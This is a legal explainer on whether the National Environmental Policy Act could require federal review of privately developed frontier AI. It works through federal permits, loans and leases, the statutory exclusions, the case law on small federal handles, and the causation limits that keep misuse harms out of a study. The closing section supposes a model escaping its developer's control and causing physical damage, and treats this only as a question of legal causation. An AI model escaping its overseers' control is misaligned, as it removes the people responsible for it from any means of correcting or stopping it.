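# Finding a federal action that could trigger review of privately developed AI

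## Why private AI development falls outside federal environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a United States law in force since January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them, and to publish the findings. Highways, dams, pipelines and oil leases go through this process, including many private projects. Frontier models (general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones) ordinarily do not, because most come from private companies spending private capital, and NEPA puts no duty on private companies. Anyone who wants a comparable study of a model before training or release must therefore first find a federal action connected to the model, such as a grant, permit, lease, contract or licence. Lawyers call such an action a federal nexus or, more loosely, a hook.

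### Who must study what

The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (House Office of the Legislative Counsel, 2025), as it stood in July 2025, requires "all agencies of the Federal Government" to write a detailed statement on any proposal for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The statement covers the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects, the harms the agency could not avoid if it went ahead, and a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing. It also weighs short-term use of the environment against long-term productivity and lists any federal resources the agency could not recover.

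Under that wording, review requires a major federal action that has significant effects. Since 2023, a major federal action has meant one under substantial federal control and responsibility. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) adds that the agency must have discretion over the decision and some control over the outcome. Discretion matters because an official who must approve every applicant who meets fixed criteria could not use a study's findings to change the decision. An agency need not prepare an environmental document if its action is not final, if a categorical exclusion covers the action, if preparing the document would conflict with another law, or if the agency has no choice in the matter and no authority to take environmental factors into account.

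Agencies review actions under NEPA at three levels. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that an agency has found does not normally affect the environment significantly, so the agency writes neither an environmental assessment nor an environmental impact statement. If significant effects are not foreseeable, or if their significance is unknown, the agency writes an environmental assessment, a public document of at most 75 pages due within a year. The assessment ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to prepare an environmental impact statement. The statement can run to 150 pages, or 300 for a proposal of extraordinary complexity. The agency has two years to finish it and must ask for public comment at the start. Because the significance of an AI model's effects is often disputed, an agency reviewing one would often start with an environmental assessment.

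Few federal actions get a full impact statement. NEPA covers more than 100,000 federal actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). *Defining “Major Federal Action” in NEPA* (2023), from IFP, a think tank that argues for a narrower law, gives about 12,000 assessments and 200 impact statements a year. The two counts come from different years, but if both are roughly right, one action in 500 produces an impact statement and nearly nine in ten end with an exclusion. About 99% of assessments find no significant impact, according to IFP's *How the White House Can Reform NEPA* (2025).

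NEPA does not require an agency to choose the safest option at any level of review. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency may publish a study which finds that a dam will ruin a river, and then approve the dam. People disagree about how much the duty to study impacts achieves. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, which tracks changes to the law, points to many cases in which information about a project's design, or about alternatives to it, changed a decision for the better. David Bookbinder, a critic of recent amendments, is more pessimistic about what happens once an agency has made up its mind. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026) writes that judges know an agency which has to redo a poor study will probably reach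 the same result. Both views can be right if a study does most of its good early, while the design can still change. For an AI model, that would favour a review before training over one in the week before launch.

An AI project is less likely to fall under NEPA now than in 2025. The President signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). The act narrows the set of decisions that count as major federal actions, as Johansson (2026) reported of the Senate text in *BAAJA and NEPA*. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). They will have no government-wide NEPA rules to follow, because the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that had issued those rules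 since the 1970s, finished rescinding them in January 2026.

### A warehouse in a wetland

Suppose a company wants to build a warehouse on its own land with its own money, and one corner of the site is a wetland. Before filling that corner, the company needs a Clean Water Act permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. IFP uses this permit as its example of real discretion. The Corps can require a different site, a new design or measures to limit the damage, or it can refuse the permit.

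The Corps's decision on the permit is therefore a federal action, and the duty under NEPA falls on the Corps. The Corps chooses the level of review. It may let the company, which knows the project best, draft the document, but it must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for the contents. The company supplies information, and the Corps then decides whether to issue the permit. If the study is inadequate, the Corps, not the company, has violated NEPA.

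NEPA applies only when a federal agency has a decision to make, however large the harm. If the warehouse were built a few hundred metres away on dry ground, and the company needed no other federal permission, NEPA would not apply, even though the lorries, noise and lost farmland would be the same.

Federal approval does not always trigger review. IFP's contrasting example is the mineral patent, which grants title to mining land. The government must issue the patent once an applicant meets uniform criteria and cannot refuse on environmental grounds, so there is no review, even though a mine may do far more damage than a warehouse.

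### From the first investment to release

The physical side of developing a frontier model is mostly a warehouse-like data center, which can be built on dry ground without a federal wetlands permit. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the legal research institute LawAI, divides the subject into hardware, the creation of models and their spread. Smaller categories show more clearly where federal officials are involved.

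A developer first raises money from investors or lenders, and no agency approves the plan to build a model. If the company sells shares to the public, the Securities and Exchange Commission checks what it tells investors but does not assess whether the product is safe. If an investor is foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States may screen the deal for national security risks. That screening is a federal decision, but it concerns who owns the company, and LawAI places it among the less promising authorities.

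Next the developer needs chips and a building to put them in. US rules require a licence to export advanced chips to China, but not to buy the same chips in Texas for use there. The building is more likely to trigger NEPA review, because a data centre may fill a wetland or sit on federal land. As with a warehouse, the agency would study the building and its surroundings, and it would issue the same permit whether the computers inside trained a frontier model or streamed films. Congress had data centres in mind when it wrote the 2026 act, but the provisions described in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need and do not regulate the models.

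No federal agency licenses training, the process that creates an AI model. The government came closest to doing so under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to make developers of certain powerful models report on their training, on who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and how the weights were protected, and on the results of safety tests. According to LawAI, Commerce had begun demanding these reports by late January 2024. President Trump revoked the order a year later. Even while it was in force, a developer that had filed its report could train its model without Commerce's approval, so there was no federal decision for an environmental study to inform.

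Once training ends, the developer can use the model inside the company, to write software or do research, for as long as it likes before anyone outside sees it. No official has to approve this either. The one complication is that if an item is on the Commerce Department's control list, showing it to an employee who is a foreign national can count as an export and need a licence, even inside the United States.

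Release needs no federal permission either, whether the developer sells access to the model or publishes the weights for anyone to download. LawAI notes that software open to the public without restriction generally falls outside the export rules, so those rules may apply least to publishing weights, the kind of release that is hardest to reverse. Executive Order 14409 provides for government access to some models before release, but that access is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives its customers, but usually after the harm has begun. An agency's decision to buy an AI product is plainly a federal decision, but it concerns only what the agency will use, and the developer may already have released the model to everyone else.

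### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about "NEPA for AI" tend to run together two questions with different answers.

As it stands, NEPA could apply to some part of AI development wherever an agency with discretion permits, funds or controls something with significant environmental effects. A data centre on federal land is the most obvious candidate. The lack of a physical site may not by itself rule out review, since Senate Democrats' summary of late changes to the 2026 act, *ENR and EPW Democrats' Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, assigns lawsuits about "projects with no physical location" to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bigger obstacle is the absence of a federal decision. Where NEPA does apply, it produces a study of environmental effects such as the use of cooling water, which does little to address the worry that a model will help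 its users attack computer networks.

The other question is which government act could be the basis for a new review, modelled on NEPA but concerned with what the AI system itself can do. The review would use NEPA's method of advance study, alternatives, publication and comment, but its legal authority would have to come from whichever statute lets the government grant the licence, sign the contract or make the order. Each of those statutes has its own purposes and limits. There is some precedent for using another law in place of NEPA, since courts have excused agencies from writing a separate NEPA document when a different statute already required a process equivalent in substance and procedure. In those cases, however, Congress had written the other process into law.

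A permit for a data centre is therefore good evidence on the NEPA question but weak evidence on the NEPA-style one. The reverse may be true of export licences, because a licensing decision can depend on what a model is able to do but hardly depends on its environmental effects. LawAI's memo bears on the NEPA-style question. Its short answer on whether existing powers could support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI is "no". That answer does not settle the question, since a duty to study and disclose is much less demanding than a licensing system, but it suggests that old statutes may apply to AI only in limited ways.

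### Six questions to ask of any hook

The wetlands permit works well as a hook for warehouses in wetlands. Seeing why gives a way to judge the candidates for AI.

1. Which developers does it catch? The permit catches everyone who fills a wetland, careful or careless. A condition on federal grants would catch only developers that take grants, and they may not be the ones building the most capable models.

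2. At what moment? The Corps decides before the bulldozers arrive. For a model, the useful moments are before training, before internal use and before release. A hook that operates only at release comes too late for anything that goes wrong inside the company.

3. Can the agency say no? The Corps can refuse or impose conditions, and so the developer takes the study seriously. The official who issues a mineral patent can do neither. Some advocates of AI review might settle for publication alone, on the ground that an embarrassing report has a force of its own. NEPA does not go that far, since it excuses an agency from study when the agency has no choice to make.

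4. What may it ask about? The Corps may ask what the fill will do to the water. It has no business asking whether the company's warehouse software is secure. Every power comes from a statute with a purpose, and questions about a model have to fit that purpose.

5. Can the developer avoid it? The warehouse company can build on dry ground. An AI developer might turn down the contract, lease private land or train the model abroad. How much this matters depends on the price of avoidance. A company will move a building a few hundred metres to save a year, but it may not give up a large market.

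6. Can anyone enforce it? Neighbours can sue the Corps over a poor study. Since December 2026 they must have commented during the review and must file within 150 days, and if they win, the court can only send the study back for correction. The permit stays in effect meanwhile, so the company may have finished the warehouse before the Corps has finished the study.

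## Testing whether a federal connection is strong enough

A federal permit or loan may be too slight to bring a private project under NEPA, or it may bring in only the part that the agency controls. The first question is whether the agency's own act is a major federal action. If it is, the second is how much of the private project the review must cover. An Army Corps decision on a permit to fill a wetland is nearly always a federal action, but people sue over whether a permit for one corner of a site obliges the Corps to study everything the company plans to build. Environmental lawyers call this the small-handle problem.

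### The 2023 definition

Congress first defined "major Federal action" in 2023, when it amended NEPA in that year's debt-ceiling law. Under title 42, section 4336e(10) of the U.S. Code, the term means an action that the agency carrying it out "determines is subject to substantial Federal control and responsibility". The Council on Environmental Quality's earlier rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), covered an "activity or decision subject to Federal control and responsibility", so the important additions are "determines" and "substantial". The law firm Perkins Coie thinks "substantial" narrows the law. It also calls the definition a significant departure, because courts used to judge whether an agency had read the term reasonably, and the test now includes the agency's own determination. An agency that doesn't want to do a study now has more room to decide that it doesn't have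 to, especially since the Supreme Court told judges in Seven County (2025) to defer to agencies on NEPA questions.

The definition of a "major" action is poorly drafted. *On the Perils of Hasty Drafting*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet written while the bill was still before Congress, points out that the definition doesn't distinguish major actions from minor ones and drops the older reference to an action's effects. Worst, the definition is nearly circular, because it depends on whether an agency controls something the agency itself is doing, which it almost always does. Several of the exclusions that follow cover what private parties do, which doesn't fit a definition about what agencies do. The post predicted a good deal of litigation and suggested that courts might end up ignoring the definition and applying only the exclusions, which is also the practical way to test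 a possible federal connection.

### Working through the exclusions

Three of the seven exclusions in the 2023 text will rarely matter for AI: general revenue-sharing money, certain small-business loan guarantees, and enforcement actions. Because enforcement actions are excluded, a Federal Trade Commission case against a developer could not trigger NEPA. The other four exclusions need more care.

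NEPA excludes a "non-Federal action" that gets little or no federal money, or that has little or no federal involvement and an outcome that federal agencies cannot control. Because "or" joins these two conditions, a company could argue that a project without federal money escapes NEPA even if it needs a federal permit. That reading would exempt most private pipelines and the wetland warehouse. The better answer is that the Corps's permit decision is a federal action even though the warehouse is not, and the Corps still reviews permits for privately funded projects.

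The statute gives no figure for "minimal". According to Arnold & Porter's *Big Changes to NEPA This July* (2025), the Energy Department compares a project's federal and private money, and NEPA may not apply if the federal share is small. Under that approach, $50 million in federal money could be decisive for a university laboratory but minimal for a $10 billion campus, where it would be 0.5% of the cost.

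*Loans and other aid without control.* A loan, loan guarantee or other financial assistance falls outside NEPA if the agency "does not exercise sufficient control and responsibility" over how the recipient uses it or over the effects. What counts as sufficient is again unsettled, since the Council on Environmental Quality has withdrawn a 2024 rule that tried to define it. According to Nossaman's *National Environmental Policy Act Regulations*, aid could qualify under that rule if the agency had authority to refuse some or all of the money because of environmental effects, had authority to attach conditions dealing with those effects, or otherwise exercised sufficient control. The small difference between the rule and the statute could decide a case. A lender that had the power to set environmental conditions but never used it would have met the 2024 test, but it may not "exercise" control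 in the sense of the statute.

The mineral patent is the standard example of an act the agency has no choice about. Cases are harder when an official cannot refuse to act but can still choose between, say, two routes. The Interior Department's July 2025 procedures, which Arnold & Porter quotes, put an act outside NEPA only if the governing statute is so complete and precise that the agency "retains no residual discretion" to consider environmental factors. A little remaining discretion would therefore keep the act subject to NEPA. The Corps and the Agriculture and Transportation Departments use similar language.

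An agency's decision is outside NEPA if its effects lie entirely outside US jurisdiction. A federal loan for a data centre in Norway would probably be excluded. A loan for one just across the Canadian border might not be, if the centre drew down a lake shared with the United States.

### When a small permit brings in the whole project

If none of the exclusions applies to the act, the agency must decide how far the federal action extends. The main authority on this question is a line of federal appeals court decisions, most of them older than the 2023 definition. Each federal appeals court covers its own region and need not follow the others.

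In *Winnebago Tribe of Nebraska v. Ray* (1980), utilities planned a 67-mile power line between Iowa and Nebraska. They needed a Corps permit only for the 1.25-mile crossing of the Missouri River, less than 2% of the route. The Corps limited its study to the crossing, and the Winnebago Tribe sued. The Tribe reasonably argued that the line could not be built without the crossing, so the Corps could in effect veto the whole project. The Eighth Circuit accepted that the Corps might have this practical veto but held that it did not give the Corps legal control beyond the river. The court considered how much discretion the agency had over the federal part, whether the government had given the project direct financial aid, and whether the overall federal involvement was enough to turn an essentially private project into a federal one. Courts still use those factors, although the last is close to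 being the question the test is meant to answer.

The Fifth Circuit had reached a similar result earlier that year in *Save the Bay v. Army Corps*. DuPont was building a titanium dioxide plant on the Mississippi coast and needed a Corps permit for the pipeline to carry its wastewater into the bay. The court held that the pipeline permit did not make the plant a federal action.

In *Macht v. Skinner* (1990), Maryland was building a 22.5-mile light rail line through Baltimore with state funds. A federal transit agency had paid about $2.5 million towards preliminary studies of possible extensions, and the state needed a Corps permit because the line crossed wetlands. Residents argued that the funding and the permit together made the railway a federal project. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the money for studies did not commit the government to pay for construction and the Corps had discretion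 over only a negligible part of the line.

The same court went further in *Sierra Club v. Army Corps* (2015). Enbridge's Flanagan South oil pipeline ran 593 miles from Illinois to Oklahoma, mostly over private land. It needed federal easements in some places and the Corps's approval for nearly 2,000 water crossings. Together, these covered about 27 miles, less than 5% of the length. The Sierra Club wanted one study of the whole pipeline. The court held that the agencies had to consider only the stretches under federal control, even though oil would not flow through them unless Enbridge built the rest.

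*Maryland Conservation Council v. Gilchrist* (1986) is the main case on the other side. Montgomery County, Maryland, planned to build a highway through a state park without federal highway money. But the state had bought the park partly with federal funds, so the Interior Secretary had to approve the change of use, and building through wetlands required a Corps permit. The county wanted to start with the sections outside the park, which needed no approval. The Fourth Circuit held that the highway was a major federal action and that a court could stop the county from building up to the park boundary before the federal officials had decided. If the road had already reached the park on both sides, the officials would have had little choice about the section inside it.

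Gilchrist is hard to reconcile fully with Winnebago, since a power line that reaches both banks of a river also puts pressure on whoever decides whether to allow the crossing. One difference is that the park in Gilchrist mattered in itself, and the route through it determined where the rest of the road would go. Another is that more than one federal agency had to approve the project in Gilchrist. The case would be more useful to a lawyer in the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and its very large cluster of data centres, than to one elsewhere.

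The percentage alone isn't decisive, because it also matters whether a company can build around the federal part. In *Save Our Sonoran v. Flowers* (2005), a developer planned a gated community on 608 acres of Arizona desert. Washes, the dry channels that carry storm water, covered about 31 acres, roughly the same share as the federal part of the Flanagan South pipeline. But they ran all through the site, so the developer could hardly build anything without touching one. The Ninth Circuit upheld an order stopping construction and held that the Corps had to look at the whole development.

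In 1988 the Corps incorporated much of the early case law into its permit rules, and the examples in those rules are still useful. For a long power cable that crosses a river, the Corps reviewed only the crossing. For a shipping terminal, which cannot function without dredging and wharves, it normally reviewed the buildings on shore as well. If a company filled a wetland and built on the fill, the Corps also reviewed what was built there. It reviewed the entire project only if the regulated work, together with anything other federal agencies regulated or funded, made up a substantial portion of it. The Corps replaced these rules in July 2025.

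### What has changed since 2025

The government-wide regulations have been rescinded, so each agency applies the statute through its own procedures, and some agencies are still writing theirs. ESA's *Permitting Policy Tracker* describes an Environmental Protection Agency proposal that would remove references to the rescinded rules and narrow the agency's reviews to the proposed federal action and its reasonably foreseeable effects. With separate procedures, two agencies dealing with the same campus may use different tests for "minimal" funding or "sufficient" control.

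Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), issued in July 2025, covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI training, inference (running a finished model), simulation or making synthetic data. It also covers the power lines, turbines, chips and other equipment they need. A project qualifies for faster permitting if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand. It can also qualify on national security grounds or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. A campus for training frontier models would easily qualify.

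Under Section 5(c) of the order, federal loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives are not a major federal action if the agency lacks "substantial project-specific control" over how the recipient uses them. Agencies must also presume that aid below 50% of total project costs does not amount to substantial federal control. The order also directs the Commerce Department to start a programme of loans, grants and other support for the same projects. It therefore offers data centres more federal money while making that money less likely to trigger a review.

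The presumption is weaker than it looks, for a few reasons.

Congress made control the test for loans, and a share of the cost is only rough evidence of control. A bank that lends 20% of a building's price and insists on approving the plans has more control than one that lends 60% and asks only for repayment. The 50% line is a presumption, so evidence about a particular loan should be able to overcome it. The order cites the statutory exclusion for loans, and agencies must carry out the order consistently with applicable law, so a court could find that an agency that clearly controlled a project had no right to rely on the 50% line. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue an agency for doing a study despite the presumption.

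The order does not define "total project costs", and the definition could matter a great deal for an AI campus because the chips are so expensive. If the land, buildings and power supply cost $3.5 billion and the chips cost another $6.5 billion, a $2 billion federal loan would equal 57% of the project's cost without the chips and 20% with them. The developer would want to count the chips because that lowers the federal share.

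The December 2026 act changes the definition of "major federal action" again. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), on the bill as introduced, describes a new section 3 of NEPA that would contain the definitions and a longer list of exclusions. Other agencies would also have to accept the lead agency's decision on whether a project needs a study. If the lender were the lead agency for a campus and found that no study was necessary, the Corps could not ask for one.

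A summary by ENR and EPW Democrats (those on the Senate's energy and environment committees) describes late changes to the bill that give some idea of what the longer list covers. Projects with Transportation Department money are excluded only if the federal share is less than $10 million. Loans under two named transport programmes stay within NEPA. Broadband projects with federal funding are excluded where they follow a right-of-way that an agency has already analysed. None of these changes is about AI, but the exception for transport loans suggests that the drafters expected the exclusions to cover other kinds of lending. Loans to AI campuses have no such exception, so the case for reviewing them is probably weaker now than under the 2023 text.

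It could have been weaker still under a different bill, the SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025. Foley Hoag's *SPEED Act Passes House* explains that, under this bill, an agency's action could not count as major solely because it involved federal funding. Nobody would then need to ask how much control came with a loan, unless there was some other federal involvement.

### A $10 billion campus

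Suppose a company plans a $10 billion AI campus on 400 acres of its own land. A federal agency will lend it $2 billion on ordinary commercial terms and will have no say over the design. The company also needs a Corps permit to fill 3 acres of wetland in one corner, where it wants to put a building. It needs no other federal approval.

The loan probably does not trigger NEPA. It covers 20% of the cost, which is hard to call minimal, but the lender has no control over what the company builds, and the executive order's presumption supports the same conclusion. The permit does trigger NEPA, since the Corps can refuse it or require changes. The review would likely be an environmental assessment of the fill and its effects, and perhaps the building on top, but probably not the other 397 acres, because the fill is less than 1% of the site and the company could have put the building somewhere else.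 An opponent would argue that the loan and the permit together make the campus federal. The Corps's old rules gave that argument some support because they counted funding from other agencies, but Macht and Sierra Club weigh against it.

Small changes to these facts can alter the answer a good deal.

1. *The loan is $6 billion.* At 60% of the cost, the presumption no longer applies. But the order contains no opposite presumption for aid above half, and a lender with no control over the project can still rely on the exclusion for loans. The answer may well stay the same.

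2. *The loan is still $2 billion, but the agency must approve the cooling system and the power supply before it pays out.* Now it exercises control, and over systems that serve the entire campus. Under the 2023 text this is a good case for reviewing all of it, despite the 50% presumption. The exclusions in the 2026 act could still rescue the lender.

3. *A tax credit that goes to every qualifying builder replaces the loan.* Officials have no choice about who gets it, so the credit does not trigger NEPA. The wetlands permit does, exactly as before.

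4. *The company moves the building and leaves the wetland alone.* There is no permit and so no review of any kind, although the government is still lending $2 billion.

5. *The company fills 0.4 acres instead of 3.* It can probably use a nationwide permit, a standing approval that the Corps issues for a whole class of similar work. The one for commercial buildings covers up to half an acre. The Corps does its NEPA study when it issues the nationwide permit and not site by site, an approach that the D.C. Circuit accepted in Sierra Club. Executive Order 14318 also told the Army to consider whether data centre projects need a nationwide permit of their own. One with a higher limit could take the original 3 acres out of individual review as well.

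6. *The 3 acres are narrow streams that run through the whole site.* If the company cannot put up a data hall or lay a road without crossing one, Save Our Sonoran supports a review of the entire campus. The acreage is the same as in the original example and the result is close to the opposite.

7. *The wetland lies across the only route for the power line.* Without the permit the campus has no electricity. Under Winnebago this is a practical veto and not legal control, so the Corps studies the crossing. An opponent could cite Gilchrist, but would do better to show that the place where the line crosses decides the layout of the campus.

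8. *The company starts building on the dry land before the Corps has decided.* In most places it can go ahead at its own risk. In the Fourth Circuit an opponent could try to stop the work, on the ground that a half-finished campus would leave the Corps with no real choice about the wetland. The attempt would probably fail if the company could finish the campus without filling it.

9. *The state has already studied the campus under its own environmental law.* Under the 2026 act, according to the Congressional Research Service's account of the bill as introduced, a state review that is functionally equivalent to NEPA can excuse the federal agency from writing its own. Bookbinder objects that the bill has no requirements for how good the state's review must be. The Corps might then have a major federal action and still write nothing.

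10. *The company leases all 400 acres from a federal agency.* The agency now controls the ground under every building and can refuse the lease or attach conditions to it. Nobody has to argue from a small permit to a large project, because the federal decision covers the entire site.

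## Checking what a triggered review would examine

A federal lease may bring a whole AI campus under review without requiring the agency to study what the models trained there could do. NEPA covers only environmental effects with a close enough causal link to the federal decision. The Supreme Court has set these limits in three main decisions, and the limits exclude most of what worries people about frontier AI.

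### How the Supreme Court limits the study

In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident while the other was down for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, kept the other reactor closed until it could decide whether a restart was safe. A group of residents told the NRC that a restart would cause severe psychological harm in the area. An appeals court held that the NRC had to look into this because NEPA covers effects on health, including psychological health.

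The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). It agreed that NEPA can cover psychological health, but held that "environmental" refers to the physical environment and that a harm counts only if it has a reasonably close causal relationship with a change in that environment. The Court compared this to proximate cause, the rule in injury cases that people are liable only for harm closely enough connected to their conduct. The residents' distress would come from the risk of an accident, which was not a change in the physical environment because a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world".

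The Court gave the example of federal rules so strict that they force hospitals to close. Patients might die, but their deaths would not be environmental effects, since "the gravity of harm does not change its character". This is a problem for advocates of AI review, who argue largely from how grave the harm could be. But the Court did not exclude unlikely disasters. It said the effects of an accident, if one happened, were "an entirely different case" from the effects of fearing one, and noted that the NRC had already studied several possible accidents.

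In the second decision, *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the President planned to lift a ban on new permits for Mexican trucking companies, but Congress had barred the federal truck safety agency from processing their applications until it wrote new safety rules. The trucks could not enter without those rules, yet the agency studied only the effects of extra roadside inspections and ignored the trucks' exhaust. The Court unanimously upheld this. By law, the agency had to register any company that met the safety and financial requirements, so it could not keep trucks out because they polluted. The Court held that an agency with "no ability to prevent a certain effect" is not the legal cause of that effect.

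The challengers in *Public Citizen* also argued that a study would at least inform the public. The Court replied that NEPA requires agencies to inform people so that they can influence the agency's decision, which they cannot do if the agency has no power to act on their comments.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) narrowed the study further. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. Its impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages with appendices, but it did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway would make possible. The Board estimated that the extra oil could add up to 0.1% to global greenhouse gas emissions, about as much as Sweden produces. The Supreme Court held, without dissent, that the Board did not have to analyse the drilling and refining further.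 Under the majority opinion, a separate project breaks the causal chain even if it is foreseeable, and particularly if the agency does not regulate it. Pollution from the project under review still counts when it drifts downwind or flows downstream.

The boundaries of a project are not always obvious. The Court gave the example of a housing development built next to a ski resort at the same time as the resort. In such cases, judges must accept any reasonable boundary the agency draws. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, found that agencies won 71% of the NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided on substance in 2025.

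Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result in *Seven County* on narrower grounds. They thought the Board had no authority to reject a railway because of what other people would do with the oil, since a railway must carry any cargo its customers reasonably request. Sotomayor added that the more authority an agency has to prevent an effect, the greater its duty to consider it. The wording of each agency's statute is therefore very important for AI.

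### What a study of the campus would cover

The agency leasing out the campus would have to look at land clearing, noise, cooling water, wastewater and the exhaust from any turbines or backup generators on the site. These are ordinary environmental effects, and the lease gives the agency power over them.

The study is less certain to cover emissions from grid electricity. Suppose a utility 50 miles away builds a gas plant to supply the campus, or runs an old one harder. Under *Seven County*, an agency need not consider the effects of the "construction or increased use" of a separate project, so the study might leave out what could be the largest source of the campus's emissions. The agency may choose to include them, but a court probably won't require it to. If the company put the same gas turbines on its own site, the study would cover their emissions. A power plant next door that served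 only the campus would be more like the housing beside the ski resort.

Customers' use of the finished models is even further removed. The Utah railway's main purpose was to move oil, yet drilling and refining still fell outside the study. The same reasoning would apply if an opponent argued that the company is building the campus specifically to train the models.

### Job loss, cyber misuse and biological misuse

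Job loss is the easiest of these to judge, and the hospital example nearly settles it. If models from the campus replaced 50,000 clerks, the harm would come from employers' decisions, not from a change to air, land or water. Agencies sometimes discuss social and economic effects alongside environmental ones, as the truck agency did in its assessment, but under the old government-wide regulations those effects alone could not require an impact statement.

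Most cyber misuse also falls outside NEPA because it doesn't change the physical environment, even when it causes serious harms such as stolen records, ransom payments or a bank that can't open for a week. NEPA can cover the damage from an attack that released chlorine from a chemical plant, but causation would then be in dispute. The company would have to train and release the model, someone else would have to use it for a crime, and the plant's defences would have to fail. An agency that leases out land has little or no control over any of these steps.

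Biological misuse fits the word "environmental" better, since a released pathogen could infect livestock, crops or wild animals. A lawyer for the agency might argue that a disease passing only between people is more like the hospital closures, though a court could well find that argument too clever. Courts have applied NEPA to federally funded recombinant DNA research, but the concern in those cases was the organism itself. A model would only provide help, and a person would still have to make and release the organism. As with an attack on a chemical plant, the case depends on whether NEPA covers crimes by third parties.

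### When someone causes the harm on purpose

The closest precedents are two cases about terrorist attacks on nuclear sites, which came out in opposite ways.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), local groups challenged a planned storage facility for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The NRC had refused to consider a terrorist attack at all, and the Ninth Circuit held that the agency's reasons did not justify the refusal.

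The NRC's main argument was that an attack was too remote from its licensing decision. The court found it hard to see how the NRC could call an attack "remote and highly speculative" while conducting a "top to bottom" review of security against the same threat. The NRC also said that nobody could quantify the risk, but the court replied that the NRC could still study likely methods of attack and their consequences. The NRC claimed that the groups were asking only for a worst-case analysis, but they wanted the range of likely outcomes. On secrecy, the court cited a Supreme Court decision under which the Navy had to consider environmental effects even where it could not publish the results. Sensitive information might change the NRC's procedure, but the NRC would still have to consider the effects.

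These answers would help advocates of AI review, because officials could raise all of the same objections to studying a dangerous model. It would also be awkward for the government to call AI-assisted hacking speculative while Executive Order 14409 singles out models for their advanced cyber capabilities. That argument is limited, though, because the Ninth Circuit had held in an earlier case that taking precautions against an accident does not by itself create a duty to study it under NEPA.

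Three years later, the Third Circuit reached the opposite result in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009). New Jersey wanted the NRC to study the effects of an aircraft attack before it renewed the Oyster Creek plant's licence for 20 years. The court held that the causal chain from renewal to harm was too long, because an attack would require both a crime by someone else and a failure by all the agencies responsible for preventing it. The NRC had no authority over the airspace. The court also relied on its earlier decision that fertiliser manufacturers were not responsible for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. As a separate ground, it cited the NRC's existing finding that sabotage would do no more damage than a severe accident.

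Fertiliser is a fairly good analogy for a general-purpose model, since it is a useful product that a few buyers turn into a weapon. But under an exception in the tort rules that the Third Circuit used, a crime may not break the chain of causation if the original actor should have realised that it was creating a temptation to which a recognisable share of people would yield. That exception might fit a model with strong hacking skills and no safeguards better than it fits fertiliser.

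Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) called the result a circuit split. The split is somewhat uneven. The Third Circuit said that no circuit besides the Ninth had required a study of a hypothetical terrorist attack, and noted that Diablo Canyon involved a new facility while Oyster Creek already existed. In discussing causation, the Ninth Circuit also did not address *Public Citizen*, a decision the Supreme Court has since relied on heavily in *Seven County*. The Third Circuit's approach now looks stronger, but the Ninth Circuit's decision still matters because that court covers California, where several leading AI developers are headquartered.

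The Diablo Canyon groups' win gained them little beyond a supplementary environmental assessment from the NRC. Mothers for Peace went back to court to challenge the assessment and to ask for a closed hearing on the sensitive material. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge and denied the request for a hearing.

AI misuse is a harder case than either of these. The NRC licensed the buildings that terrorists might attack and regulated their security, so the nuclear cases are closer to a bomb attack on a data centre. The worry with AI misuse is that AI developed in the data centre will help someone attack a distant target, and the agency that leases out the land regulates neither the AI nor the target.

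### Losing control of a model

If a model escaped its developer's control and did physical damage, the harm could happen without a criminal intervening, which makes it more like a reactor accident, which NEPA covers, than a terrorist attack. Senator Jackson, a sponsor of the law, told the Senate in 1969 that the country did not intend to take actions which "endanger the continued existence or the health of mankind". The Court quoted this in *Metropolitan Edison*, but emphasized his next words, about air, land and water.

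A court would first ask whether the danger was more than speculation. In the 1980s, opponents of an Air Force emergency radio network argued that it would make nuclear war more likely and would be a prime target in one. The Ninth Circuit, which later decided the Diablo Canyon case, held that the connection between the network and nuclear war was too remote for NEPA. The gravity of nuclear war did not make up for that remoteness, so a warning about human extinction would also need evidence of how a particular federal decision could lead to it.

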